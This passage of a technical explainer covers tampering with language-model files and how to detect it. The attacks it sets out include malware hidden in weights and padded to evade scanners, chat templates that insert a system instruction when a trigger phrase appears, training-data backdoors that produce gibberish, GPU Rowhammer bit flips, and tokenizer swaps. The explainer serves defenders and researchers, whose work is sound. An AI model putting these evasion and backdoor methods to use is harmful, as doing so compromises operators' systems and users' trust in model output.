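An attacker whose program is already on the machine can still benefit from hiding malware in a model, because the extracting program can be small and look harmless while the model brings in the larger and more recognisable malware. When the researchers uploaded some of their altered models to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, none of the 58 products flagged them. For an operator, the extractor is the part to look for, and it could be custom model code, a pickle file, a script in the repository or, as with Mir2k, a command that the model prompts the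 user to run.

### Detection and removal

ThreatRoundup reports that neither antivirus products nor pickle scanners flagged the live Mir2k files in the 2026 attacks. The attacker had added about half a megabyte of filler after one copy of the trojan, which defeats scans that check only a file's last few kilobytes, and had compressed the other copy. According to Cornelißen, Hugging Face's own virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, and many language models are larger.

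Poisoned templates have no malicious file for such software to find. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

Templates are still easier to check than weights, because a person can read them. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*, a large-scale analysis of GGUF templates, found that nearly all GGUF models have one. Most are copies. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates across more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. An operator can compare a model's template with the original developer's, and any added lines will stand out. But many organisations change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. The researchers also suggest searching automatically for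 templates that check the user's message for a phrase and then add a system instruction. They say this would have caught both poisoned files in their evaluation, though an attacker who expected the search could disguise the code.

Düzgün's free tool, `gguf-radar`, looks for suspicious templates and hidden bytes without running the model. It can also rebuild a GGUF file without the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged. Cornelißen, who hadn't tested it, advised reading its code and running it in isolation because the project was two days old at the time.

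Removing hidden data requires changing the weights. Wang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning, pruning (deleting unimportant weights) or compression. The model can tolerate small changes to its weights, but a hidden program won't run if many of its bits are wrong. For example, converting EvilModel's 32-bit weights to bf16 would discard 16 of the 24 hidden bits in each one. Quantising a model to 4 or 8 bits should also destroy data hidden in the original's low bits. However, quantising doesn't protect against data hidden afterwards, and most GGUF users download files that someone else has quantised.

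### What the scan could not find

Düzgün's method would have missed several kinds of attack. It read headers and file ends only in repositories with GGUF files, about 7% of the total, so "3.27 million repositories scanned" overstates how much the scan examined. Checking templates and trailing bytes also doesn't reveal malicious custom model code, so the method would have missed the `qwen2-tiny` decoys, which hid their miner in a Python script.

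Fetching only the two ends of each file also left out nearly all the weights, where an attacker could hide malware using EvilModel's method. The scan might also have missed a well-disguised template. It covered one website on one day, the same day Mir2k switched on its templates. The scan therefore shows only that Hugging Face hosted at least five malicious models at the time.

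## Can someone make a model return nonsense on purpose?

People can sabotage a model by planting text in its training data, editing or replacing its published files, or changing bits in the memory of a running server. None of these methods requires malware in the download. Some owners also lock or scramble their own weights, so that anyone who copies the model without permission gets poor output or nonsense.

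### A phrase that sets off gibberish

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers measured how many malicious documents an attacker would have to add to the training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the intended behaviour was gibberish.

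Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training text of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

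To measure gibberish, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They then calculated the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when the tokens are hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

| Poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity at the end of training |
|---|---|
| 100 | No reliable effect |
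| 250 | About 240 in the smallest model, 400 to 520 in the others |
| 500 | About 355 to 460 in all four sizes |

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same number of documents was enough to plant the backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours.

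The triggered output looked like a random mixture of words, symbols and characters from several languages, but it was more predictable than the output of a network with random weights. A perplexity of 500 is 6.2 nats per token, about half the loss from a uniform guess over Qwen2's vocabulary. The training documents may explain why. They averaged 1,680 tokens, roughly twice what their parts should add up to, probably because the random tokens came from a different tokenizer and the model's tokenizer split many of them into pieces. Once a model has produced the first piece of a rare word, the next piece is easier to predict.

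### Why such a model passes ordinary tests

As with a poisoned chat template, test prompts can expose the backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger, and a standard set of questions is very unlikely to include an unusual phrase that an attacker chose. In the experiments, perplexity without the trigger stayed low throughout training. A poisoned model's files also match the developer's hashes, because the developer unknowingly trained and published the backdoored weights.

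A phrase similar to the trigger may not reveal it either. Souly and colleagues also taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model still answered in English when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead.

An operator is more likely to discover the problem by accident. Anthropic suggests that an attacker could put the trigger on a website so that models fail when they retrieve its pages. The server would work well except on requests involving that site, and those requests would also fail on any other machine running the same model.

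Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training, but those models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger of them had been trained on less text than usual for their size.

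Someone who fine-tunes an existing assistant and publishes the result could avoid this problem by adding the backdoor last. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not try a gibberish backdoor, but it should be no harder to add this way.

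### Flipping bits in a graphics processor

Attackers can also change the copy of the weights in memory without altering the files. Memory chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly drains charge from nearby rows, and if enough leaks away before the chip next refreshes them, a bit flips. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write.

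Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make this attack work on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They first hammered their own memory to find bits that would flip, then released that memory so that the victim's program would load its model there. Finally, they hammered the neighbouring rows again. The card has a defence that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours, but it appears to track only 16 rows in each bank of memory, so the researchers overwhelmed it by hammering more than that.

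The researchers found only eight bits that would flip in the four banks they tested. They used four of them against five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, and reported the worst result from 50 attempts on each model. Two of the bits landed on the highest exponent bit of a weight and reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two landed in the mantissa and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points. Fifty attempts took about half an hour, but eight were usually enough to ruin a model.

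This attack needs unusual access. The attacker must run programs on the same graphics card as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. The card's error correction must be off, and the victim's software must reuse freed memory in a predictable way. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an A100, a common data-centre card, or on an RTX 3080.

### One well-chosen bit in a language model

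Random bit flips usually do little harm to a language model, as the fault tests on Phi-3.5-mini showed. An attacker with a copy of the weights can choose a bit that does far more. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, rank the weights with a score:

$$S_i = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| \times \max_b \left|\Delta w_{i,b}\right|$$

The first factor measures how strongly the model's loss $L$ responds to a small change in weight $w_i$. The second is the largest change that flipping a single bit $b$ could make to that weight. The search excludes flips that would push the weight outside the range of the other weights in its layer, so the altered weight doesn't stand out and is less likely to cause an overflow that stops the program.

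The researchers tested the 100 highest-scoring candidates on 100 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. For every model in the table, at least one single flip reduced accuracy to 0%:

| Model, with bf16 weights | Accuracy before | Single bits found that push accuracy below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 38 |
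| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 40 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% | 22 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 68% | 52 |

Random guessing would score 25% here, so a score of 0% probably means the answers were unusable. The counts are minimums, because each round of the search tried only 100 candidates. The search took 18 minutes on one A100 for Qwen3-14B. Using 8-bit weights gave only a little protection. When the search could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip was still enough in 11 of 14 tests.

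In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the dangerous bits were in an early feed-forward layer, in the same kind of tensor that holds the super weights. Protecting that tensor would not be enough, because when Guo and colleagues excluded it from the search, they found 18 other bits that could each ruin the model.

However, Guo and colleagues changed the bits in software rather than with Rowhammer. A real attacker would have to place a chosen weight in a memory cell that flips in the right direction. The study therefore shows how fragile the models are, but not how often an attack would succeed.

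An attacker may prefer fluent but poor answers to gibberish. *SilentStriker* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on language models often made the output incoherent, which is easy to detect. Its own method flips about 50 bits to make answers much worse while keeping the text fluent. This takes more flips, but users are less likely to notice poor answers in fluent text than random tokens.

### One bit in the serving software

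In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real Rowhammer flips to make language models return gibberish. They attacked the code that tells the graphics processor what to do and left the weights unchanged. Many servers compile a model's operations into faster code while running. Control code on the main processor then chooses the compiled version and sends the work to the graphics processor. Flipping one bit can reverse a yes-or-no decision in the control code, so that the graphics processor skips or misdirects part of the calculation.

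The attack worked on all four models the researchers tried:

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flipped bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.78 | 2,524 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.12 | 120 million |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.92 | 411 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.04 | 14,600 |

The first two rows were measured on Wikipedia text and the other two on the correct options in three picture questions, so the two pairs aren't comparable. DeepSeek's perplexity of 120 million is 18.6 nats per token, far worse than a uniform guess. The damaged text models repeated the word "the" and fragments such as "0.0.1.0".

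Wang and colleagues needed to know about the PyTorch software that ran the models, but not about the models themselves. They also had to run a program on the same physical computer. On a smaller Qwen3 model, they tested two defences designed to protect weights, and neither prevented the gibberish.

Reversing a different decision made replies 97 to 125 times slower but left the output unchanged, so an operator who checked only the text would have missed that attack.

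Comparing the weight files with their hashes would not detect this fault, because the weights are intact. The fault can affect several models on one computer, and rebooting should clear it by loading a clean copy of the software from disk.

### Does error-correcting memory stop these attacks?

Error-correcting memory stops GPUHammer, which flips isolated bits. Turning it on slowed machine-learning tasks on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the card's memory. Error correction would probably also have stopped the single flip in JITterFlip, but Wang and colleagues ran their Rowhammer attacks only on a computer without it. They note that other researchers have bypassed error correction in the main memory of servers.

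Error correction has limits on graphics cards too. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack, which hammers the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows. With error correction off, it caused 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer. With so many flips, several sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, the unit that the card's error correction protects.

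| Wrong bits in one block | What the card does | What an operator would see |
|---|---|---|
| One | Corrects the error | Normal output and a higher error count |
| Two | Detects the error and stops all work on the card | A crash |
| Three | May make a false correction and continue | Possibly nonsense, with no alarm |

On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, about one per hour of hammering, and only one silent error. **Error correction therefore turns most of these attacks into crashes, not random tokens.** A crash still takes the service down until the card is reset.

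Lin and colleagues also used uncorrected errors to gain full control of the host computer, which is much more serious than bad output. They did not try to corrupt a language model. The attack produced no bit flips on the newer cards they tested, or on cards with other types of memory, such as the HBM in many data-centre cards.

Administrators can look for a sudden rise in corrected errors, or for rows of memory that the card has retired as faulty. Neither sign is fully reliable, because the error counter largely stops working after a few thousand errors, and a silent error doesn't cause the card to retire a row.

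### Changing the dictionary

The tokenizer is a much easier target than memory. In many repositories it is a text file, `tokenizer.json`, that pairs each token's text with an id. NVIDIA notes that such files are easy to read and edit, and that developers usually leave the tokenizer unchanged when they retrain a model. The attacker needs write access to the published repository or the operator's local copy.

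*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026), a report for HiddenLayer, shows that changing a single tokenizer entry can alter a model's output. The network still produces the same token id, but the tokenizer turns it into different text. In one demonstration with Microsoft's Phi-4, every web address in the output led through a server controlled by the attacker. In another, a harmless request to list files became a command to delete one. The attack works with safetensors, ONNX (another model format) and GGUF. It can also survive fine-tuning, which doesn't rebuild the vocabulary.

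Divyanshu wanted to control the output, but someone who wanted gibberish could shuffle the text of many tokenizer entries. The output would then look much like it does when an operator accidentally loads another model's tokenizer. Restoring the original tokenizer file would completely repair the model.

A tokenizer can also carry sabotage from one model to another. Developers sometimes give a model the vocabulary of a second model, called the donor, and calculate embeddings for the tokens the first model lacks. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) describes a "breaker token" that does no visible harm in the donor but takes over the output of the model that receives it. In one example, the token filled an entire 256-token reply. The usual quality checks on the donor did not reveal the problem. Replacing the tokenizer file alone wouldn't repair the receiving model, because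 the harmful embedding is in its weights.

### Replacing all the weights

An attacker who can upload files to a repository can replace the weights with random tensors of the same shape, without having to find a critical bit. The new files will load normally.

The attacker could get access by stealing the publisher's password or by working for the publisher. Operators who haven't pinned a revision would then receive the new weights the next time they download the model. In *Silent Injection*, reddotrocket describes this risk and looks for unpinned downloads in 1,668 public code repositories that use Hugging Face.

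A flaw in a shared service could expose many publishers at once. TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* reports on a bot that converted models to a safer format and proposed the new files to the models' owners. Researchers found that attackers could impersonate the bot, or run their own code during a conversion and alter the model. Owners would have had little reason to suspect a change that appeared to come from the bot.

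Replacing the files leaves clear evidence. The new files differ from any earlier copy, and the repository's history shows when they were uploaded and by which account. But the new files match the hashes the site currently displays, so checking them against those hashes won't reveal the replacement.

### Owners who lock their own models

Some model owners want stolen copies to be useless. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) describes model locking, which degrades a model's output for anyone without a secret key. According to the survey, this is a small field compared with watermarking, which helps to prove who owns a model but doesn't stop anyone from using it.

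One way to lock a model is to change the order of its weights. A simple feed-forward layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a function $\phi$ to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $W_2$. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders a list, then

$$W_2P^{\top}\,\phi(PW_1x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1x)$$

Reordering both of the layer's matrices in the same way doesn't change its output. Reordering only one sends the numbers to the wrong places, and the layer returns nonsense until someone restores the order. The weights all keep their values, so their average, spread and extremes would look normal.

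*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) reports that randomly swapping even a small share of Qwen-3-8B's attention heads and feed-forward columns severely reduced its MMLU score, and that fine-tuning alone could not fully repair the damage. The paper's own method avoids this damage by training a model from the start to work with its weights in two arrangements. The public gets a working model, and a key gives access to additional abilities, so an operator without the key should not see random tokens.

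A different lock removes a small set of important weights and uses them as the key. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), accuracy without the key fell almost to random guessing. With the key, fine-tuning worked as well as it did on unprotected models, because later training changed only the weights in the key. The paper leaves large language models for future research and doesn't examine attackers who know how the owner selected the weights.

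*LLA* (2025) extends locking to generative models and stores the key in the processor that runs them. The owner could publish all the weights, but only a processor with the right key would run the model properly. Someone who ran the same files on an ordinary graphics card would get degraded output even though the files were undamaged.

Simple locks may not stop a determined thief. According to *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), someone who inspects a model can easily undo defences that rely on symmetries in the weights. That paper uses "locking" in another sense: its locked models are meant to answer normally but be expensive to fine-tune, so they shouldn't return nonsense.

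### Motives and traces

Gibberish suits someone who wants to disrupt a service, embarrass its operator or make a stolen model worthless. It is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to steal data or influence answers over a long period, because users notice it at once. The methods also differ in the access they need and the evidence they leave:

| Method | Access needed | Likely motive | Evidence |
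|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training text | Web pages or other text that the developer collects | Making models fail on certain topics or sites | Gibberish after one phrase, on every machine |
| Flipped bits in weights | A program on the same graphics card | Disrupting a rival or another customer | Intact files, a fault that disappears after reloading, perhaps memory errors |
| Flipped bits in serving code | A program on the same computer | Disruption or slower service | Intact files, and faults in several models on one computer |
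| Tampered tokenizer | Permission to change the repository or local files | Disruption, or control of the output | A changed tokenizer file, with the original weights |
| Replaced weights | The publisher's account or local files | Disruption or damage to the publisher's reputation | A new upload, or files that differ from an older copy |
| Locked weights | Ownership of the model | Protection against theft | Poor output on every machine without the key |

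The evidence for all these methods comes from experiments and demonstrations. None of the works describes an attacker using one of these methods to make an outside operator's model return gibberish. The closest real case is the Mir2k account, whose owner could have replaced the models' weights but changed only their chat templates.

Rowhammer is also a practical risk to shared hardware. Three of the four vulnerable cards in the GPUThor study belonged to a cloud provider, which gave customers no way to turn on error correction.

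## What can the files show before the model is loaded?

An operator can examine a checkpoint as plain data, without opening it in Transformers, PyTorch or any other loader. Hashing a file, listing an archive and reading a header don't run any code from the repository. It makes sense to start with the quickest checks, because some of them answer the question in seconds.

### Where the files came from

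A model from a well-known developer should come from that developer's own account, or from someone who names the original. On Hugging Face, a "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity, but Siddiq and colleagues point out that it isn't a security audit. The commit history shows who changed each file and when. A chat template that changed days after the upload, as in the Mir2k models, deserves a closer look, and so do unexplained new weights. The operator should examine the exact revision the server loaded, since the current files may be different. The command `hf models ls`, described in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, lists a repository's files and their sizes at a chosen revision.

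The next step is to hash the local files and compare the results with the published hashes, which `hf cache verify` does automatically. Weight files usually have SHA-256 hashes, which are 256 bits long, so a damaged file has practically no chance of matching. A match rules out damage after publication, but not a faulty or malicious upload.

How much a hash reveals about an attack depends on where the attacker intervened. Siddiq and colleagues describe three routes for delivering malicious custom code, and an attacker could use the same routes to deliver altered weights. The attacker can publish an altered copy under another account, take over the publisher's account, or change the files on their way to the operator, for example in a local cache. The table also covers poisoned training text.

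| Attack | Hash the site shows now | Hash of an earlier copy from the original developer | Signature checked against the developer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy under another account | Matches | Differs for the altered files | Fails |
| Stolen publisher account | Matches | Differs | Fails, unless the attacker also has the signing key |
| Files changed in transit or in the cache | Differs | Differs | Fails |
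| Poisoned training text | Matches | Matches | Passes |

The operator should get the hash by a different route from the files, because someone who controls a mirror site can change both.

### Signatures

A digital signature ties a model's hashes to a key that only the publisher should hold. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a standard for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a signing tool for models of any format and size. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the standard.

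NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains the method. The publisher lists every file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the whole bundle. The signature is a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Because the manifest includes the configuration and tokenizer, verification would also catch a swapped `tokenizer.json`, which a check of the weights alone would miss. IBM tells Granite users to make sure before verification that nobody has added, removed or modified files in the local copy.

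Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious model, so the operator has to check who signed it. IBM's instructions name the expected identity, `granite.preview@ibm.com`. A valid signature from a stranger shows only that the files haven't changed since the stranger signed them.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF describes a successful experiment with the model-sharing site Kaggle. But IBM calls signing an experimental feature, and Red Hat's *rh model signing* describes its tool as a technology preview. Operators will often find no signature, and a missing signature is not evidence of an attack.

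Basic signing protects only the finished files. The Coalition for Secure AI describes more advanced levels that also record how models depend on one another. Google (2025) describes dataset signing as a future goal. Until publishers sign datasets too, a signature can't show what text a developer trained on.

### Which files can run code?

An operator checking a Transformers repository can start with the `auto_map` entry in `config.json`. Siddiq and colleagues searched for repositories with custom code by looking for the tag `custom_code`, for files named `tokenizer.py`, `__init__.py` or `hubconf.py`, and for Python files whose names begin with `modeling_`, `tokenization_` or `configuration_`. An operator can use the same list, but should also look for scripts such as the fake Privacy Filter's `start.bat`, which no loader would import but a user might run.

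| Site | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face are for text generation, so people who run language models probably encounter custom code more often than the overall share suggests. The `qwen2-tiny` campaign's 31 repositories equal less than a thousandth of the 36,697 that Siddiq and colleagues counted. But custom code is more suspicious in a repository labeled as a Qwen2 model, because Transformers already includes code for that architecture.

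Much of the code in these repositories never runs when a model loads. The researchers started from the files that a loader imports, traced which others those files could call, and reached 67,009 of 128,487 Python files. An operator can read the code in the same order, but may miss some of it because Python programs can choose what to import while running. Code that defines a network's layers rarely needs to open network connections, start other programs or decode long strings of unreadable text. If the model is a copy, it is quicker to compare its Python files with the original developer's.

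Pickle files are common too. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including repositories from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Python's `pickletools` module lists the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Qin and colleagues identify three kinds that matter for security: instructions that import a function or object, call it, or alter an existing object. A weight file normally imports and calls functions that rebuild tensors. This doesn't require passing a command to the operating system, but the pickle in `lqc_model`, the 10-kilobyte decoy, did so.

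### Is the file big enough?

The configuration determines how many weights a model should have, and the number format determines how many bytes they need. The decoy's configuration matched Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers and hidden vectors of 896 numbers. The real model's feed-forward layers are 4,864 numbers wide, and its attention keys and values are 128 wide.

| Part of Qwen2-0.5B | Calculation | Weights |
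|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 151,936 × 896 | 136,134,656 |
| Attention | 24 × (2 × 896² + 2 × 896 × 128) | 44,040,192 |
| Feed-forward layers | 24 × 3 × 896 × 4,864 | 313,786,368 |
| Biases and normalisation | 24 × 2,944 + 896 | 71,552 |
| Total | | 494,032,768 |

The layers hold about 358 million weights, somewhat more than the rounded 300 million in the *Qwen2 Technical Report*. At two bytes per weight, the whole model needs 988,065,536 bytes. The decoy's weight file had room for only 5,120 weights, so it was about 96,000 times too small.

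If $N$ is the number of weights and $b$ the average number of bits for each, then

$$\text{size in bytes} \approx \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

Quantisation can't explain the decoy's small size, because even one bit per weight would take 62 megabytes. The 300 megabytes that halaali198 expected would fit a version with about five bits per weight. Multiplying the number of weights by the size of each weight works well for real models. Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion weights, so it should need about 810 gigabytes in bf16, at two bytes per weight. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) lists 811.71 gigabytes.

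A small file isn't suspicious if the configuration describes a small network, as it does for a genuine test model. Adapters are also small, because they store only changes to another model. An unexpectedly large file may hold a second copy of a shared embedding table, which would add 272 megabytes to Qwen2-0.5B. A file of the expected size can still contain random numbers.

Calculating a model file's expected size is better than using a fixed limit. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a detection system that flags files smaller than one kilobyte before it loads a model. `lqc_model` was ten times larger than that limit, and ModelShield detected it only by running it.

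### Names, shapes and unused space

A file's first bytes show whether its format matches its name. GGUF files begin with the letters GGUF, and current PyTorch archives begin with PK, which usually marks a ZIP file. Safetensors files begin with an eight-byte length, followed by an opening brace. The weight file in `lqc_model` began with the word "storages" and contained a TAR archive, a layout that PyTorch abandoned long ago. Such an old format is odd in a model uploaded in 2026, though it isn't malicious in itself.

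The safetensors header lists every tensor, so an operator can check it against the architecture. Qwen2-0.5B has 12 tensors in each of its 24 layers, plus the embedding table and a final normalisation tensor, 290 in total. Missing tensors or an unfamiliar prefix on every name would explain a network that kept its random starting values. Each tensor's end position minus its start position should equal the product of its dimensions times the bytes per number. The embedding table should take up 151,936 × 896 × 2 = 272,269,312 bytes.

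Unfamiliar tensors are also worth checking. The safetensors format requires tensors to fill the data section, but it doesn't require the model to use all of them, so someone could store arbitrary bytes in an extra tensor without breaking the format's rules.

In a GGUF file, the operator can calculate where the last tensor ends and compare this with the file's size. The padding before the weights should be shorter than one alignment unit, usually 32 bytes, whereas Düzgün's laboratory example had megabytes of it. Quantised blocks that combine a scale of zero with varied integers are also suspicious. Düzgün's `gguf-radar` can automate some of these checks.

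### What differs from a good copy?

If the hashes don't match, comparing the file byte by byte with a good copy can suggest why. The good copy could be an earlier revision, a colleague's download or a fresh one from the developer. It must have the same format and number type, because conversion changes almost every byte.

| Difference from the good copy | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| The end is missing and the rest is identical | An interrupted download |
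| A long run of zeros, often starting and ending at round positions | A download or disk write that reserved space and never filled it |
| A few isolated bits | A memory or disk fault, or deliberate bit flips |
| A few whole tensors | Fine-tuning of selected layers, a model edit or sabotage |
| Small changes in nearly every tensor | Further training or a different version |
| Only the lowest mantissa bits, across many weights | Different rounding, or hidden data |
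| The same numbers in a different order | A lock or deliberate scrambling |
| Only the tokenizer, template or Python files | An update or tampering |

Missing file endings and blocks of zeros are the easiest signs to interpret. A block of 4,096 bytes holds 2,048 bf16 weights, and trained weights are very unlikely to include that many exact zeros in a row. But some models contain zeros by design, for example after pruning, so comparing the file with the good copy can help show whether the zeros belong there.

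With isolated bits, their position matters more than their number. A random fault is equally likely to hit any of a bf16 weight's 16 bits. Seven of those are mantissa bits, and flipping one changes the weight by at most half. If $k$ independent flips occur at random, the chance that they all hit the highest exponent bit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{16}\right)^k$$

The chance of this is 1 in 16 for one flip, which proves nothing, but 1 in 4,096 for three. The location of the flips in the network can provide similar evidence. One feed-forward matrix in Qwen2-0.5B holds 0.88% of the weights, so three random flips would all fall inside a chosen matrix about once in 1.5 million cases.

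These odds overstate the case for sabotage. A faulty memory chip can repeatedly damage the same bit position or neighbouring addresses, so hardware faults aren't always independent. An investigator who notices a pattern only after seeing the damage could also have noticed many others. Attackers can also choose less obvious bits, as Guo and colleagues did by excluding flips that made a weight stand out from its layer.

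Edits to selected tensors are ambiguous because developers also make them for legitimate reasons. The makers of "uncensored" models alter weights, and a fine-tuned model may differ from its base in only a few layers. The publisher's description of the changes should account for the tensors that differ. If the publisher claims to have changed only the chat template, any difference in the weights needs an explanation.

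### Can statistics reveal damage without a good copy?

Some damage is visible in the weights alone. Zhang and colleagues found that trained language models use only about 40 of the 256 possible bf16 exponents. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight near 0.02 changes its exponent from 121 to 249, far outside the normal range. Counting the exponents would reveal this error, one of the most damaging single-bit errors, even in one weight among hundreds of millions. The count also finds NaN and infinity, but it would miss a harmful flip that keeps the weight within the usual range.

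The uneven use of exponents also makes trained weights compressible. Entropy, measured here in bits instead of nats, is the space an ideal code would need for each value. Zhang and colleagues calculated it for each of the three parts of a bf16 number. The sign and mantissa have entropies close to their maximums of one and seven bits, but the eight-bit exponent has an entropy of only about 2.6 bits. A 16-bit number therefore holds roughly 10.6 bits of information. Their method, DFloat11, gives common exponents shorter codes and reduces models to about 70% of their original size without changing any weights.

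Other measurements are similar. *ZipServ* (2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with the seven most common exponents covering over 95% of the weights. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) cites an earlier method that compressed bf16 weights by 33%.

A supposed bf16 weight file that doesn't compress at all is therefore suspicious. It may contain encrypted data, compressed data or random bytes. But compression can't distinguish a trained network from one with random starting weights. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculated exponent entropy of 2.545 bits for normally distributed random numbers, compared with 2.58 to 2.70 bits in a trained model, Nemotron-H-8B.

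| Contents, read as bf16 | Exponent entropy | Approximate information per number |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 2.57 to 2.74 bits | 10.6 bits |
| Normally distributed random weights | 2.545 bits | 10.5 bits |
| Uniformly random bytes | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| All zeros | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two kinds of weights look alike because both cluster around zero, with few values much larger than typical. Their scale hardly matters, because multiplying every weight by the same number mostly shifts all the exponents together, as Zhu and colleagues show, and leaves the shape of their distribution unchanged.

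### Trained weights or random ones?

Checking the small tensors (the normalisation weights and biases) is a quick way to test whether a Qwen2 network has been trained. Before training, the software normally sets every normalisation weight to exactly 1 and every bias to exactly 0. Training moves them away from these values. If all of them are still at those values and the large matrices have a spread of 0.02, the network has probably never been trained. An attacker could easily change the small tensors to defeat this test.

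The large matrices require a test that looks at relationships between weights. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure the amounts. If an $m \times n$ matrix contains independent random numbers with a mean of zero and a spread of $\sigma$, nearly all its singular values $s$ fall in a predictable range:

$$\sigma\left|\sqrt{m}-\sqrt{n}\right| \;\lesssim\; s \;\lesssim\; \sigma\left(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{n}\right)$$

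The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range of singular values expected from a large matrix of independent random weights. For a 4,864 × 896 feed-forward matrix with a standard deviation of 0.02, the range is about 0.80 to 1.99. *SETOL* (2025) describes this random pattern as typical of a network before training. Training makes the weights depend on one another, which can push some singular values well above the upper limit.

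A single matrix isn't enough to judge a model. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) found large outliers in some trained attention matrices, but another stayed closer to the random pattern. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) reports that the law can approximate some trained matrices, and *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) describes the threshold as only approximate for trained networks. But if every large matrix in a model looks random, the model is very unlikely to work.

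An operator can run this test with a numerical library and safetensors files, without building the network. The test can show that a network was trained, but not that it still works. Shuffling a matrix's rows or columns leaves its singular values unchanged, so a scrambled model can look fully trained. A model with one destructive bit flip may have normal singular values in every matrix except one. A backdoored model's weights are learned in training, as any other trained model's are.

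### Why can't statistics find data in the lowest bits?

The mantissa bits of ordinary weights already look almost random, so a file compresses about as well after the lowest ones are replaced with encrypted data. For normally distributed bf16 weights, Zhu and colleagues calculated that compressing the sign and mantissa along with the exponent would save only 0.081 bits per weight more than compressing the exponent alone, which leaves very little pattern for hidden data to disturb.

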